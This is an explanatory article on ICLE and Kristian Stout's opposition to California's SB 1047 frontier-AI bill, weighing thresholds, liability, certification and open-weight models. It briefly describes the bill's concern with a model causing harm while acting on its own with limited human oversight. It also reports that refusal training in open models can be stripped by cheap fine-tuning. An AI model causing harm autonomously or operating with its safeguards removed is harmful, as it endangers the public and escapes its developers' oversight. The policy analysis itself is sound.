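# Kristian Stout and ICLE's opposition to California's SB 1047 frontier AI bill

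## What did SB 1047 propose, and who are Kristian Stout and ICLE?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

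One of the bill's critics was Kristian Stout, director of innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit think tank. In June 2024, Stout and nine others sent Wiener and the legislature a letter, which ICLE published on its website, asking them to make "substantial changes" to the bill or withdraw it.

The signatories had four objections. The first was to the bill's "limited duty exemption", which freed a developer from most duties if it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in its model. The signatories saw this as writing the precautionary principle into law, which means restricting an activity until someone shows it to be safe. They also thought compliance would cost too much, and they called the bill's line between regulated and unregulated models confusing. Finally, they expected the bill to phase out the most advanced open-weight models,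 whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

The signatories also tied the bill's cost to California's finances. The state had a budget deficit and relies on taxing capital gains, so they argued that even a small movement of AI startups to other states could hurt it. They did not estimate how many firms would leave. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection disputed the premise in its June 2024 analysis of the bill, arguing that the requirements applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. Startups below that threshold had no developer duties under the bill, so any exodus would have had to come from the few firms above it or from firms that expected to cross it. The signatories also warned that California would become an outlier, because a bipartisan working group in the US Senate had suggested a different direction for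 AI law.

Ten people signed the letter, nine for eight organizations and one as an individual. It doesn't identify who drafted it, so the wording cannot be attributed to Stout alone. Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley signed for the Abundance Institute, Stout for ICLE, Lisa Nelson for ALEC Action, Logan Kolas for the American Consumer Institute, and Daniel Castro for the Center for Data Innovation. Adam Thierer signed for the R Street Institute, Jessica Melugin for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, and Nathan Leamer for the Digital First Project. Vance Ginn, a former chief economist of the White House Office of Management and Budget, signed as an individual. The letter is undated, but *ALEC Action Cautions Against Push for Problematic Artificial Intelligence Legislation in California* (ALEC Action, 2024) gives June 14, 2024 as the day the group submitted it for the legislative record. The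 R Street Institute posted the same text as *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*.

### Stout's approach to AI regulation

Law and economics, the field in ICLE's name, is an approach to law that judges a rule by the incentives it creates and weighs the harm it prevents against the burdens it imposes. One of its standard tools is the Hand formula, a negligence test from the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. A party that skips the precaution is negligent if B < PL. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would remove a 1 percent chance of a $500 million loss. PL is then $5 million, so a party that omits the safeguard is negligent. If the chance were only 0.1 percent, PL would be $500,000 and the party would not be negligent. The formula gives no clear result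 when nobody can estimate P, which is usually the case with AI catastrophes, and much of the dispute over SB 1047 is about what lawmakers should do then.

In *Systemic Risk and Copyright in the EU AI Act*, a March 19, 2024 post on ICLE's blog, Truth on the Market, Stout (2024) compared the Hand formula with the "systemic risk" category in the European Union's new AI law. Both weigh the likelihood of harm against its severity. But a court applies the Hand formula to one party's conduct in one situation, while the European category covers a whole class of general-purpose models. Stout argues that the law therefore presumes risk wherever a large model is operating and makes its provider act before anything has gone wrong. The post does not mention SB 1047, though the California bill also selected models by their size.

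Stout set out the approach at greater length eight days later, in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that had asked for views on open-weight models. Stout (2024), *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, mainly argues that regulators should respond to harms they can observe and demand solid evidence before they intervene. On this view, rules against hypothetical risks sacrifice benefits that are also hard to foresee. Stout also wanted regulators to stay neutral between open and closed models, arguing that neither is inherently more harmful.

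The comments also draw on the work of the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, who showed in the 1980s how a firm can gain by raising its rivals' costs. A large company may do this by lobbying for a rule that it can afford to follow but its smaller competitors cannot. Stout warned that AI regulation could give incumbents this kind of advantage.

Stout argued that developers already have reasons to fix dangerous faults, and cited Google's Gemini as an example. In early 2024 its image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, including some of ethnically diverse US senators from the 1800s. Google switched the feature off to repair it, and the market's reaction gave the company a further reason to get it right. Stout expected that if a chatbot revealed information about building weapons, its developer would likewise treat the leak as "a bug to fix, not a feature to expand".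 The Gemini example is weaker than it looks because the mistakes were visible at once, embarrassed Google and did little lasting damage, so there was time to correct them. SB 1047 concerned failures that might kill many people the first time they happened, with most of the loss falling on people other than the developer.

*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, a later post in Stout's *Archives* on the blog, opens by granting that AI is risky ("Of course it is"), then says the harder question is where the risk attaches and whether a proposed remedy reaches that point. In 2023 remarks to the legal news site Law.com, which ICLE reposted as *Kristian Stout on the Biden Administration's Approach to AI*, Stout had already named specific risks that deserve attention: fraud against consumers, spam calls, and police departments using facial recognition to target people they should not. Stout called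 the idea that AI is about to end the world "totally not a useful thing to think about".

Stout's known 2024 writing that bears on the dispute is short:

- March 19: the Truth on the Market post on the EU's AI law, by Stout alone.
- March 27: the comments to NTIA on open-weight models, also by Stout alone.
- June 14: the joint letter, the only one of the three that takes up SB 1047 as its subject.

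The letter therefore shows which claims about the bill Stout was willing to sign on to, but the March documents are the better guide to Stout's own reasoning.

### What the bill would have required

SB 1047 addressed very different dangers from those on Stout's 2023 list. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". A new model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, mostly floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and if that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer had to reasonably assess this cost using average cloud prices at the start of training. The bill also regulated large computing clusters, starting at a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size would need about eleven and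 a half days at full theoretical speed to perform 10^26 operations. In June 2024 the Assembly committee described the bill's targets as models so advanced that "they are not yet known to exist".

A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on more data. If it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model, the result was a new covered model and the company became its developer. Many of the original developer's duties also extended to "derivatives" of its model, which were unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some less heavily fine-tuned versions. A state agency was to begin updating the computing figures every year by 2027, but it could not change the $100 million figure, which would be adjusted only for inflation.

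The duties all related to "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- the same level of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the conduct would be a serious enough crime for a human;
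- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or from a larger software system to which the model had made no material contribution.

Most of the bill's requirements applied before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its safeguards, how it would test for the risk of critical harm, and when it would shut the model down. The public would see a redacted version, and the state's Attorney General could request the full one. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical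 harm and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

Other duties would continue for as long as the model was in use. From January 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement to the Attorney General. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) or a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. The developer could not silence or punish employees who took concerns about such risks to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. That protection would also cover contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and would extend to warnings about models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill.

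The Attorney General would mainly enforce the bill and could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the court could add a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those caps come to about $10 million and $30 million.

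The bill would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut that customer off. It also proposed a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the updated thresholds, and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which the legislature would still have had to fund.

### Votes and versions

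Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, the date given on FastDemocracy's tracker page for the act (2024). Wiener accepted a series of concessions over the summer. According to the wiki article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day.

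The signatories submitted the joint letter before most of those concessions, when the bill stood as Wiener had amended it on June 5. The letter fits that version, since it quotes both the computing test and the $100 million test and criticizes the limited duty exemption. However, it uses an outdated title for the bill, with "Systems" where the bill by then had "Models". The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis (2024) for an April 2 hearing uses the older title.

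The exemption did not last long. The Assembly privacy committee heard the bill on June 18, four days after the letter, and its amendments deleted the clause. The August amendments then removed three more features, which show up in the successive summaries on CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a bill-tracking page:

- the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have overseen covered models;
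- the fees that this office could have charged;
- the duty to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which gave way to the executive's signed statement.

One August change, however, tightened the bill by moving the first compulsory audits from 2028 to 2026. The June version had required a developer's protocol to give "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version loosened the legal standard to "reasonable care" to avoid it.

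So the bill that reached Newsom no longer contained the exemption or the fees at issue in the June letter's first two objections. A different coalition of eight organizations wrote to the governor on August 27, in a letter that the R Street Institute (2024) published as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. The coalition credited the bill's supporters with amending it in good faith, but said the bill still regulated the development of models when it should have regulated their misuse. R Street signed both letters. ICLE did not sign the second, so of the two, Stout's name is only on the June letter, a request to change or withdraw the bill.

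## Why did Stout and ICLE object to the computing-power and cost thresholds?

Stout and the other signatories thought the definition of a covered model, with its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, would confuse developers and treat competing firms unequally. They argued that the cost of a training run is often hard to determine. They also expected the planned Frontier Model Division to investigate companies' finances in search of undeclared models. They thought the rule punished whoever invested first, because computing gets cheaper and a competitor could soon train a similar model for under $100 million.

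### Measuring the cost of a training run

A company's actual spending on a model is hard to measure. It may own its chips, rent them at a private discount or share them between projects, and it also pays for staff, data and failed experiments. The bill avoided most of these problems by using average cloud prices instead of actual spending. Salaries and data did not count, and owning cheap chips did not lower a model's cost under the bill.

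Cloud rates still vary from chip to chip. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, wrote a June 2024 blog post, *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, that cited rough estimates from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark put a run of 10^26 operations at $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The same run could fall above or below the cost threshold. The bill did not say which chips belonged in the average and required only a reasonable assessment, so a developer near the threshold would have had some room to choose.

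The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version of June 5, had developers assess the cost "at the time of training", which is also vague when a run lasts for months. The version the Legislature passed in August settled this by using prices at the start of training, but it had no rule for a run that grew larger than planned. Suppose a developer plans 9.5 × 10^25 operations and then extends the run to 1.05 × 10^26. Many of the bill's duties applied before training, so the developer would learn of them too late to perform them. Neither version defined "training". Mowshowitz's later *Guide to SB 1047* counted a developer's own fine-tuning toward the $100 million, which is a sensible reading, but the bill does not state it. These gaps matter for a run near the threshold but hardly at all for one that costs $500 million.

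The worry about finances is weaker, because the test was based on market prices and a company's accounts could not show whether a model met it. A regulator would have needed to know how many operations a training run used. The June text let the Division review developers' certifications, advise the Attorney General and publish guidance on which models counted, but gave it no specific power to demand a developer's books. The Division could have obtained records from the operators of large computing clusters, who had to keep customers' identities and payment details for seven years and supply them on request. The signatories therefore had reason to expect checks on undeclared models, though these were more likely to target computing records than company finances.

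### The first company to invest

The cost test could treat two identical models differently. In an illustrative case, Company A trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations when 10^26 operations cost $100 million. Its run costs $110 million, so the model is covered. If computing prices fall by 30 percent a year, Company B can do the same run six months later for about $92 million, and its model is not covered. The cost would fall below $100 million after a little over three months.

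| Time after A's run starts | Cost of the same run | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 months | $110 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 6 months | $92 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 12 months | $77 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 24 months | $54 million | 2.0 × 10^26 |

The signatories called this result "nonsensical". It came from an amendment that Wiener had made nine days before the letter. Until June 5, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever it cost. It also covered models that developers could expect to perform as well as a model trained with that much computing power in 2024. The earlier version would have covered B's model. The amendment deleted the performance clause and added the $100 million test. This change was meant to spare smaller developers. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that cheaper computing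 would otherwise have brought smaller companies under the law.

Mowshowitz objected to the same amendment for the opposite reason: "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." As prices fell and training methods improved, the models the law did not cover would become more powerful. Mowshowitz still hoped the practical effect would be small, because the leading developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on each model.

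One safety argument for treating A and B differently is that nobody has much experience with models of that size when A trains its model, while B can learn from A's tests what such models can do. The argument fails if those tests reveal a serious danger, because B's model would share it and B would have no duty under the bill to guard against it. The Assembly privacy committee conceded in its June analysis that the legislature might have to change the $100 million figure if models of 10^26 operations proved dangerous after their cost had dropped below it.

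The signatories also said that a company that crossed the threshold would be "regulated in perpetuity". This was an overstatement when they wrote it, because the bill covered models rather than companies, and A could test its finished model and, if the results allowed, claim the limited duty exemption. The committee's amendments later made the complaint more accurate by removing that exemption. Under the final text, A's annual duties would last as long as its model remained in use. A later fall in prices would not end these duties, because the calculation used the price at the start of training.

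The final text no longer left the operations figure to the legislature alone, so the state agency could have removed A's old model from coverage by raising the figure to 10^27. The agency had much less power to extend coverage to more models. As Mowshowitz points out in his guide, once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, lowering the operations figure has no effect, because the dollar test still excludes the cheaper models.

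### Compliance costs and competition

The signatories based their argument about cost on two parts of the June text. One was the certification filing fee, which the Division could set no higher than the reasonable cost of running its program. Neither the bill nor the signatories gave an amount, so it is unclear whether the fee would have mattered to a company with a $100 million training run.

Their complaint about guidance from "multiple sources" was better founded. Developers had to "implement all covered guidance", which meant guidance from the Division and the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as well as the best practices of companies building comparable models. The bill had no rule for conflicts between them. If NIST recommended one test and a competitor used another, a developer apparently had to run both. The August text solved this by requiring developers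 only to "consider" guidance and industry practice.

The signatories said these costs would burden "many AI companies," discourage new startups and drive some firms out of California. But the $100 million threshold, as Brookings noted, exempted startups, small businesses and academics. Mowshowitz argued that a company spending over $100 million on computing for one model cannot claim to be too small to comply.

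The reply is less complete for startups that raise a lot of money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists Inflection, founded in 2022, among the few companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. A company like that could reach the threshold within a few years, and some compliance costs are the same whatever the size of the model. If audits, testing and paperwork cost $5 million, they would add 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.5 percent to the cost of a $1 billion run.

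The letter presents the threshold as a penalty on the largest investors that helps competitors who arrive later and spend less. In the March comments to NTIA, Stout had warned of the reverse, that uniform rules could "entrench the dominance of a few large players". Both effects are possible, but they apply to different companies. A firm just below the threshold would gain an advantage over everyone above it, while a firm just above it would be at a disadvantage to the largest companies because it would have the same fixed costs and a smaller budget.

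Stout's warning also applies less well to SB 1047 than to the federal executive order that the March comments criticized. That order defined the models it covered by their size and dangerous abilities, without a minimum cost. Stout asked how a startup developer "working out of a garage" could commit to open development under the order's reporting rules, but SB 1047's cost test excluded that developer.

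The large AI companies' positions on the bill do not show a clear attempt to burden competitors. In *In Support of SB 1047*, Scott Aaronson defended the bill against the official position of OpenAI, a former employer, and noted that Anthropic had come to think its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic had also obtained amendments that weakened enforcement. OpenAI's opposition is only modest evidence that the bill was not a way for established companies to raise their rivals' costs, since a company can oppose a rule even if it would hurt its competitors more.

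The June text contained a competition measure that the signatories did not mention. It required developers selling access to covered models and operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform prices and avoid "noncompetitive activity in determining price or access". The measure might have helped startups that buy computing or build products on other companies' models, but the August amendments removed it.

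### Computing power as a measure of risk

Stout also questioned whether size is a good reason to regulate a model at all, and objected to the European Union's presumption that scale creates risk. In the NTIA comments, Stout proposed that regulators sort AI by its application instead. Search algorithms and chatbots would follow basic guidelines, while systems used by the police or the military would face impact assessments and continued monitoring. A later post on Stout's blog describes AI as "most dangerous where people actually use it".

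The same chatbot can correct an essay or explain how to culture a pathogen, yet Stout's scheme would put it in the low-risk group. Stout accepted that helping to create chemical, biological or nuclear weapons was an obvious subject for regulation. The remaining dispute was over how to find the models capable of giving such help before someone used them for it.

The bill's defenders treated computing power as a first filter, because a developer knows roughly how much computing it plans to use before there is a model to test. Under the final text, a developer whose model crossed the threshold had to assess the model's danger, but crossing it did not mean that the state considered the model dangerous. This answers part of Stout's objection to presuming risk, although the developer had to pay for protocols and audits even if the model turned out to be harmless.

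The Assembly committee admitted that the threshold of 10^26 operations could miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones. Leading models in June 2024 used about 10^25 operations, and the committee thought a model of that size might one day be able to cause critical harm. It also thought models above the threshold might prove harmless. Fine-tuning was a further problem because it can change a model's behavior with very little computing. The committee cited leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. OpenAI said that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, or 65 million times less text than the leaked figure for GPT-4.

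Models above 10^26 operations now exist, though outsiders can only estimate how many. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that analysts thought only a few had passed that threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projects 10 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, counting only notable models rather than every model that would qualify.

Counting the models above a computing threshold is difficult partly because outsiders often have to infer how much computing a model used. For its list of models above 10^25 operations, Epoch AI reviewed releases from companies with enough hardware, then searched benchmark results for other models that scored as well as ones known to be that large. The benchmark search works only if computing power and ability are related, and it can mistake an efficient small model for a large one.

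Computing power still broadly tracks ability. Epoch AI calls it "a useful proxy" and points to its link with benchmark scores. It is a less reliable guide when comparing any two models, because better methods get more from the same computing and developers now do a lot of work after the initial training. The Carnegie Endowment notes that California's later AI law, SB 53, counts the operations used in fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Leaving these out would miss some of the computing that makes a model capable.

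Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use a fixed threshold must either raise it over time or deal with many models. SB 1047's cost test would have raised the threshold automatically. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million in mid-2024 and prices fell by 30 percent a year, the smallest covered training run in mid-2030 would use about 8.5 × 10^26 operations, before adjusting for inflation. The signatories attacked this effect of falling costs as unfair, but it would also have kept many of those 200 models outside the law.

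## What did they say about liability, certification and open models?

The signatories mainly objected that SB 1047 would make developers "guarantee", even before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. They called this impractical for a general-purpose technology and warned of "criminal and civil liability for actions beyond their control". Their objection about open models came from the same worry, because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over them.

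### "Guarantee" and reasonable assurance

The signatories' word "guarantee" did not fit the bill as it stood in June. They applied it to the limited duty exemption, which was optional. Under the June 5 text, a developer could claim the exemption before training only if the planned model would be no more capable than another exempt model or one that clearly lacked "hazardous capabilities", meaning the ability to enable a critical harm. Otherwise, the developer could still train the model if it took the bill's precautions and no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It would then test the finished model and could claim the exemption at that point.

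The bill also required less than a guarantee. The developer had to provide "reasonable assurance", which was defined as something short of "full certainty or practical certainty", a definition added in the June 5 text. Brookings found that other opponents had exaggerated the standard in the same way, and thought this had probably helped to get it removed.

Reasonable assurance was still a demanding standard. The model must not even "come close" to a hazardous capability, after allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. Showing that nobody could ever make a model do something dangerous is much harder than showing that it does. Brookings, which defended the bill, accepted that developers struggle to find out everything a frontier model can do.

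The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a "catch-22", saying that a developer had to train a model to learn whether it qualified but could not train it until it knew. The second claim was wrong, because the bill allowed developers to train a model if they took the precautions. The California Assembly's privacy committee still quoted the complaint with approval and agreed that it was confusing to assess a model that did not yet exist. It also saw little sense in fully exempting some of the largest models. At the June hearing, whose transcript CalMatters published, Wiener accepted the exemption's removal. This eliminated the clause that the signatories had attacked, along with the only way for a developer of a harmless covered model to escape most of the duties.

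### Certification and perjury

The criminal liability discussed in the letter came from certifications that developers had to sign under penalty of perjury. Under the bill's June text, a developer had to file one when it claimed the exemption before training. It had to file another, with its test methods and results, within 30 days of releasing a model. If the model was not exempt, it also had to file a third kind every year.

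Brookings explained that perjury in California requires willfully stating that something is true while knowing it is false. An executive who honestly reported the test results would not have committed perjury, even if a terrorist later misused the model. The bill did not provide for jailing developers "simply for failing to anticipate misuse", an idea the startup accelerator Y Combinator had promoted.

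Under the June text, a developer that made an honest mistake in claiming the exemption before training also stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. But an exemption counted as unreasonable if the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk, such as one that NIST or the developer of a comparable model had identified.

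Some risk of prosecution remained, because the annual certification involved judgment. It had to cover the hazardous capabilities a model "may reasonably possess" and the chance that the safety protocol would fail. If an executive played down that chance and an internal email showed serious doubts, a prosecutor might have had a case. Brookings reported fears that an ambitious prosecutor would abuse the provision, but noted that perjury charges are rare and convictions even rarer.

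The August amendments ended the dispute over criminal penalties. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists their removal among the main changes, which left only civil penalties for false statements to the authorities.

### Reasonable care, penalties and lawsuits

The same amendments replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how both compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. Brookings expected the change to reduce rigor in safety but increase legal certainty, because courts have applied reasonable care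 for centuries.

The amendments also changed what the Attorney General could obtain in court:

| | June 5 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Annual declaration | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement without that penalty |
| Penalty of up to 10% of computing cost, or 30% for later violations | Any violation from 2026 | Only violations from 2026 that caused harm or an imminent threat |
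| Injunctions | Only after harm or under an imminent threat | No such condition |

Supporters saw the new limit on penalties as a serious loss. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Gary Marcus quoted a summary by the ethicist Carissa Véliz, which said the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Brookings read the amendment the same way. The final text the California Legislature passed is less clear. It restricts the percentage penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat but lists injunctions separately, without that restriction, so the Attorney General could at least have argued for a court order against a careless developer before anyone was hurt.

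On top of the percentage penalties, the Attorney General could recover damages, punitive damages and legal fees. Computing cluster operators and auditors who broke the rules faced much smaller fines, of up to $50,000 for a first violation. The California Legislature (2025) later passed SB 53, which required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents but did not impose comparable liability for the harm itself.

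Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaching the bill's safety duties. Employees could ask a court to stop retaliation against them. The bill gave victims of an attack no new right to sue, but they could still bring an ordinary negligence claim because the bill left other laws in place.

The bill's defenders stressed that last point. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that companies wrongly assume nobody can sue them over software, when the common law has no exception for harm caused by a computer. If he is right, the bill added less liability than the signatories suggested, though it did add a public enforcer, large penalties and written duties that a court could judge the developer against.

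By August, the signatories' complaint about criminal liability no longer applied, and neither did the word "guarantee". Their complaint about civil liability still applied, but less strongly. A developer could still be liable for someone else's attack if it had not taken reasonable care to prevent it, and it still had to write its safety protocol before training began.

### The least-cost avoider

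The June letter does not explain who should be liable instead. ICLE addressed that question in September 2024, in comments on NIST's draft guidance about the misuse of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. ICLE filed the comments in its own name, but several passages closely follow Stout's March comments to NTIA.

ICLE argued that liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can reduce the chance of harm at the lowest cost. It said developers should have to take reasonable measures against foreseeable risks, in proportion to their control over the people using their models. ICLE wanted courts to decide this case by case. It opposed a general rule making developers presumptively liable, because different firms may supply the computing power, the data, the trained model and the finished service.

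A hypothetical example shows the appeal of this approach. A developer rents its model to a company that runs a chatbot for network engineers. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that a customer will use the chatbot for a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage, so the expected annual loss is $5 million. The chatbot company knows its customers and could screen them for $200,000. The developer sees only anonymous requests, so equally effective monitoring would cost it $3 million. Either precaution would cut the annual chance of an attack to 0.1 percent and the expected loss to $500,000.

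Each precaution costs less than the $4.5 million of expected loss it would prevent, so under the Hand formula either party might look negligent when considered alone. But only one of them needs to act, because once the chatbot company has screened its customers, the developer would spend $3 million to remove part of the remaining $500,000 loss. Liability should therefore fall on the chatbot company.

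Now suppose the chatbot company has only $50,000 in assets. It cannot lose more than that in a lawsuit, so screening reduces its expected loss by $450 a year, and it has no financial reason to spend $200,000. The attacker probably can't pay $500 million either. If the developer is liable, it has a reason to spend the $3 million or, better, to make customer screening a condition of using its model. The final bill would have allowed such a condition but prohibited developers from using access contracts to pass their own liability on to customers.

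If the attacker downloads the model and runs it privately, no chatbot company is involved. Apart from the attacker, only the developer could have reduced the danger at its source, and it had to do so before release. ICLE's principle would often point to the developer here, and ICLE accepted that presumptive liability may sometimes be appropriate. SB 1047 dealt with the kind of harm that most attackers and small companies could never pay for. Its final standard of reasonable care was close to the duty that ICLE described. The remaining difference was that ICLE wanted courts to define the duty case by case, while the bill set out protocols, tests and audits in advance.

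### The case for stricter liability

Some critics thought the bill was too lenient on developers. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, objected that the May version held a developer liable only if it had failed to take the required precautions. Nobody yet knows how to make frontier models reliably safe, so a developer could follow every accepted practice and still cause a disaster. The Attorney General would then struggle to prove a violation, especially if nobody had thought of a better precaution at the time.

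Weil's answer was strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were careful. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting and crop dusting. The activity must be uncommon and carry a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thought training the largest models met both conditions. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for new safety methods instead of doing just enough to satisfy the law.

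Strict liability would not be enough for the worst disasters, because a company can pay only what it has. If a developer worth $10 billion has a model with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected payment is only $10 million. A $50 million safeguard could therefore be worthwhile for the public but a bad investment for the company. Weil proposed compulsory insurance, with required coverage that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages after smaller accidents, based on how much worse the outcome might have been. Weil also criticized the bill for basing penalties on training costs, which may have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

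ICLE considered strict liability a poor fit for much of the AI industry because it thought courts should weigh a product's benefits against its harms. Weil had already answered the more general objection that strict liability holds back innovation, arguing that a model that does more good than harm should be profitable even after the developer has paid for the harm. This argument works for a company that sells its model, but it is less convincing for one that gives its model away, since most of the benefits go to other people while the company would pay for all the damage. Strict liability could then stop a release that would do more good than harm. Weil accepted that the bill might substantially inhibit open development, but thought the danger justified doing so.

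### Open-weight models

The signatories predicted "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". They acknowledged that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but argued that developers could not keep releasing weights if they remained liable for what strangers did with them.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune a copy to remove the refusals. According to Brookings, doing this to leading open models costs less than $2.50 and takes 45 minutes. The developer cannot recall the copy, repair it or find out who has it. Yet both the June and August texts of the bill required safeguards against harm from modified copies as well as the original. The Assembly committee also had doubts about making the original developer responsible for a model's safety after others had fine-tuned it, writing, "It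 is not clear that this is possible."

Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* applied this to Meta, which had just released the largest version of Llama 3.1. Training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the bill's threshold, but its successor might have crossed it. Meta's lawyers would then have had to consider whether the company could be liable for versions it had never seen, and their safest advice might have been to keep the weights private. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, also expected organizations to become more cautious about releasing weights. His Interconnects article *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* argued that lawmakers should mostly regulate the finished systems in which companies deploy models.

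But "near today's frontier" was too broad. A developer could have released an open model as large as the leading ones of June 2024 without duties under the bill, and even larger ones as computing became cheaper. Understanding AI itself forecast a two-tier market, in which the most capable models were proprietary and the open ones much weaker. That would still have been a loss for anyone who needed an open model as good as the best proprietary one.

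Stout had described the benefits of open models in the March comments to NTIA. Open models let startups build products without first training their own, which helps them compete with established companies. Outside experts can examine the models and report security problems early. Researchers in different countries can adapt them, and Stout cited brain-tumor diagnosis and materials science as fields where AI research benefits from such collaboration. The June letter added that safety researchers rely on open models to study how AI systems work internally.

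Stout did not claim that open models were always better. A closed system can offer more consistent quality and faster security fixes, and Stout noted that few consumers choose the open-source operating system Linux for their own computers. SB 1047 formally met his demand for neutrality because it applied the same duties to open and closed models. But those duties were much harder for developers of open models to meet, since they could not monitor users or update every copy after release.

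### Shutdowns and fine-tuning

The signatories did not use an argument common among opponents, that the bill's shutdown requirement would end open AI because nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The June 5 text gave that argument little support. It limited shutdowns to machines under the control of the developer or a computing cluster's operator, and it excluded models supplied under a standard license that the parties had not negotiated individually, as most open releases are.

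The committee tried to simplify this wording but made it less clear. Its version limited the shutdown requirement to copies "controlled by a developer", whether modified or not, but put no such limit on "a covered model" itself. The Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li criticized the requirement after this change, and Brookings accepted that the wording could have caused confusion. The August text removed the ambiguity by applying the limit to the original model too.

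The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning addressed a different concern, the effect on startups. A company also had to reach a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, although the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning at any cost, which would have affected many startups. At the 2024 price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, reaching that threshold would have cost $30 million. If prices fell by 30 percent a year, the cost would drop to $10 million after about three years, and from then on the dollar limit would have protected startups that used even more computing.

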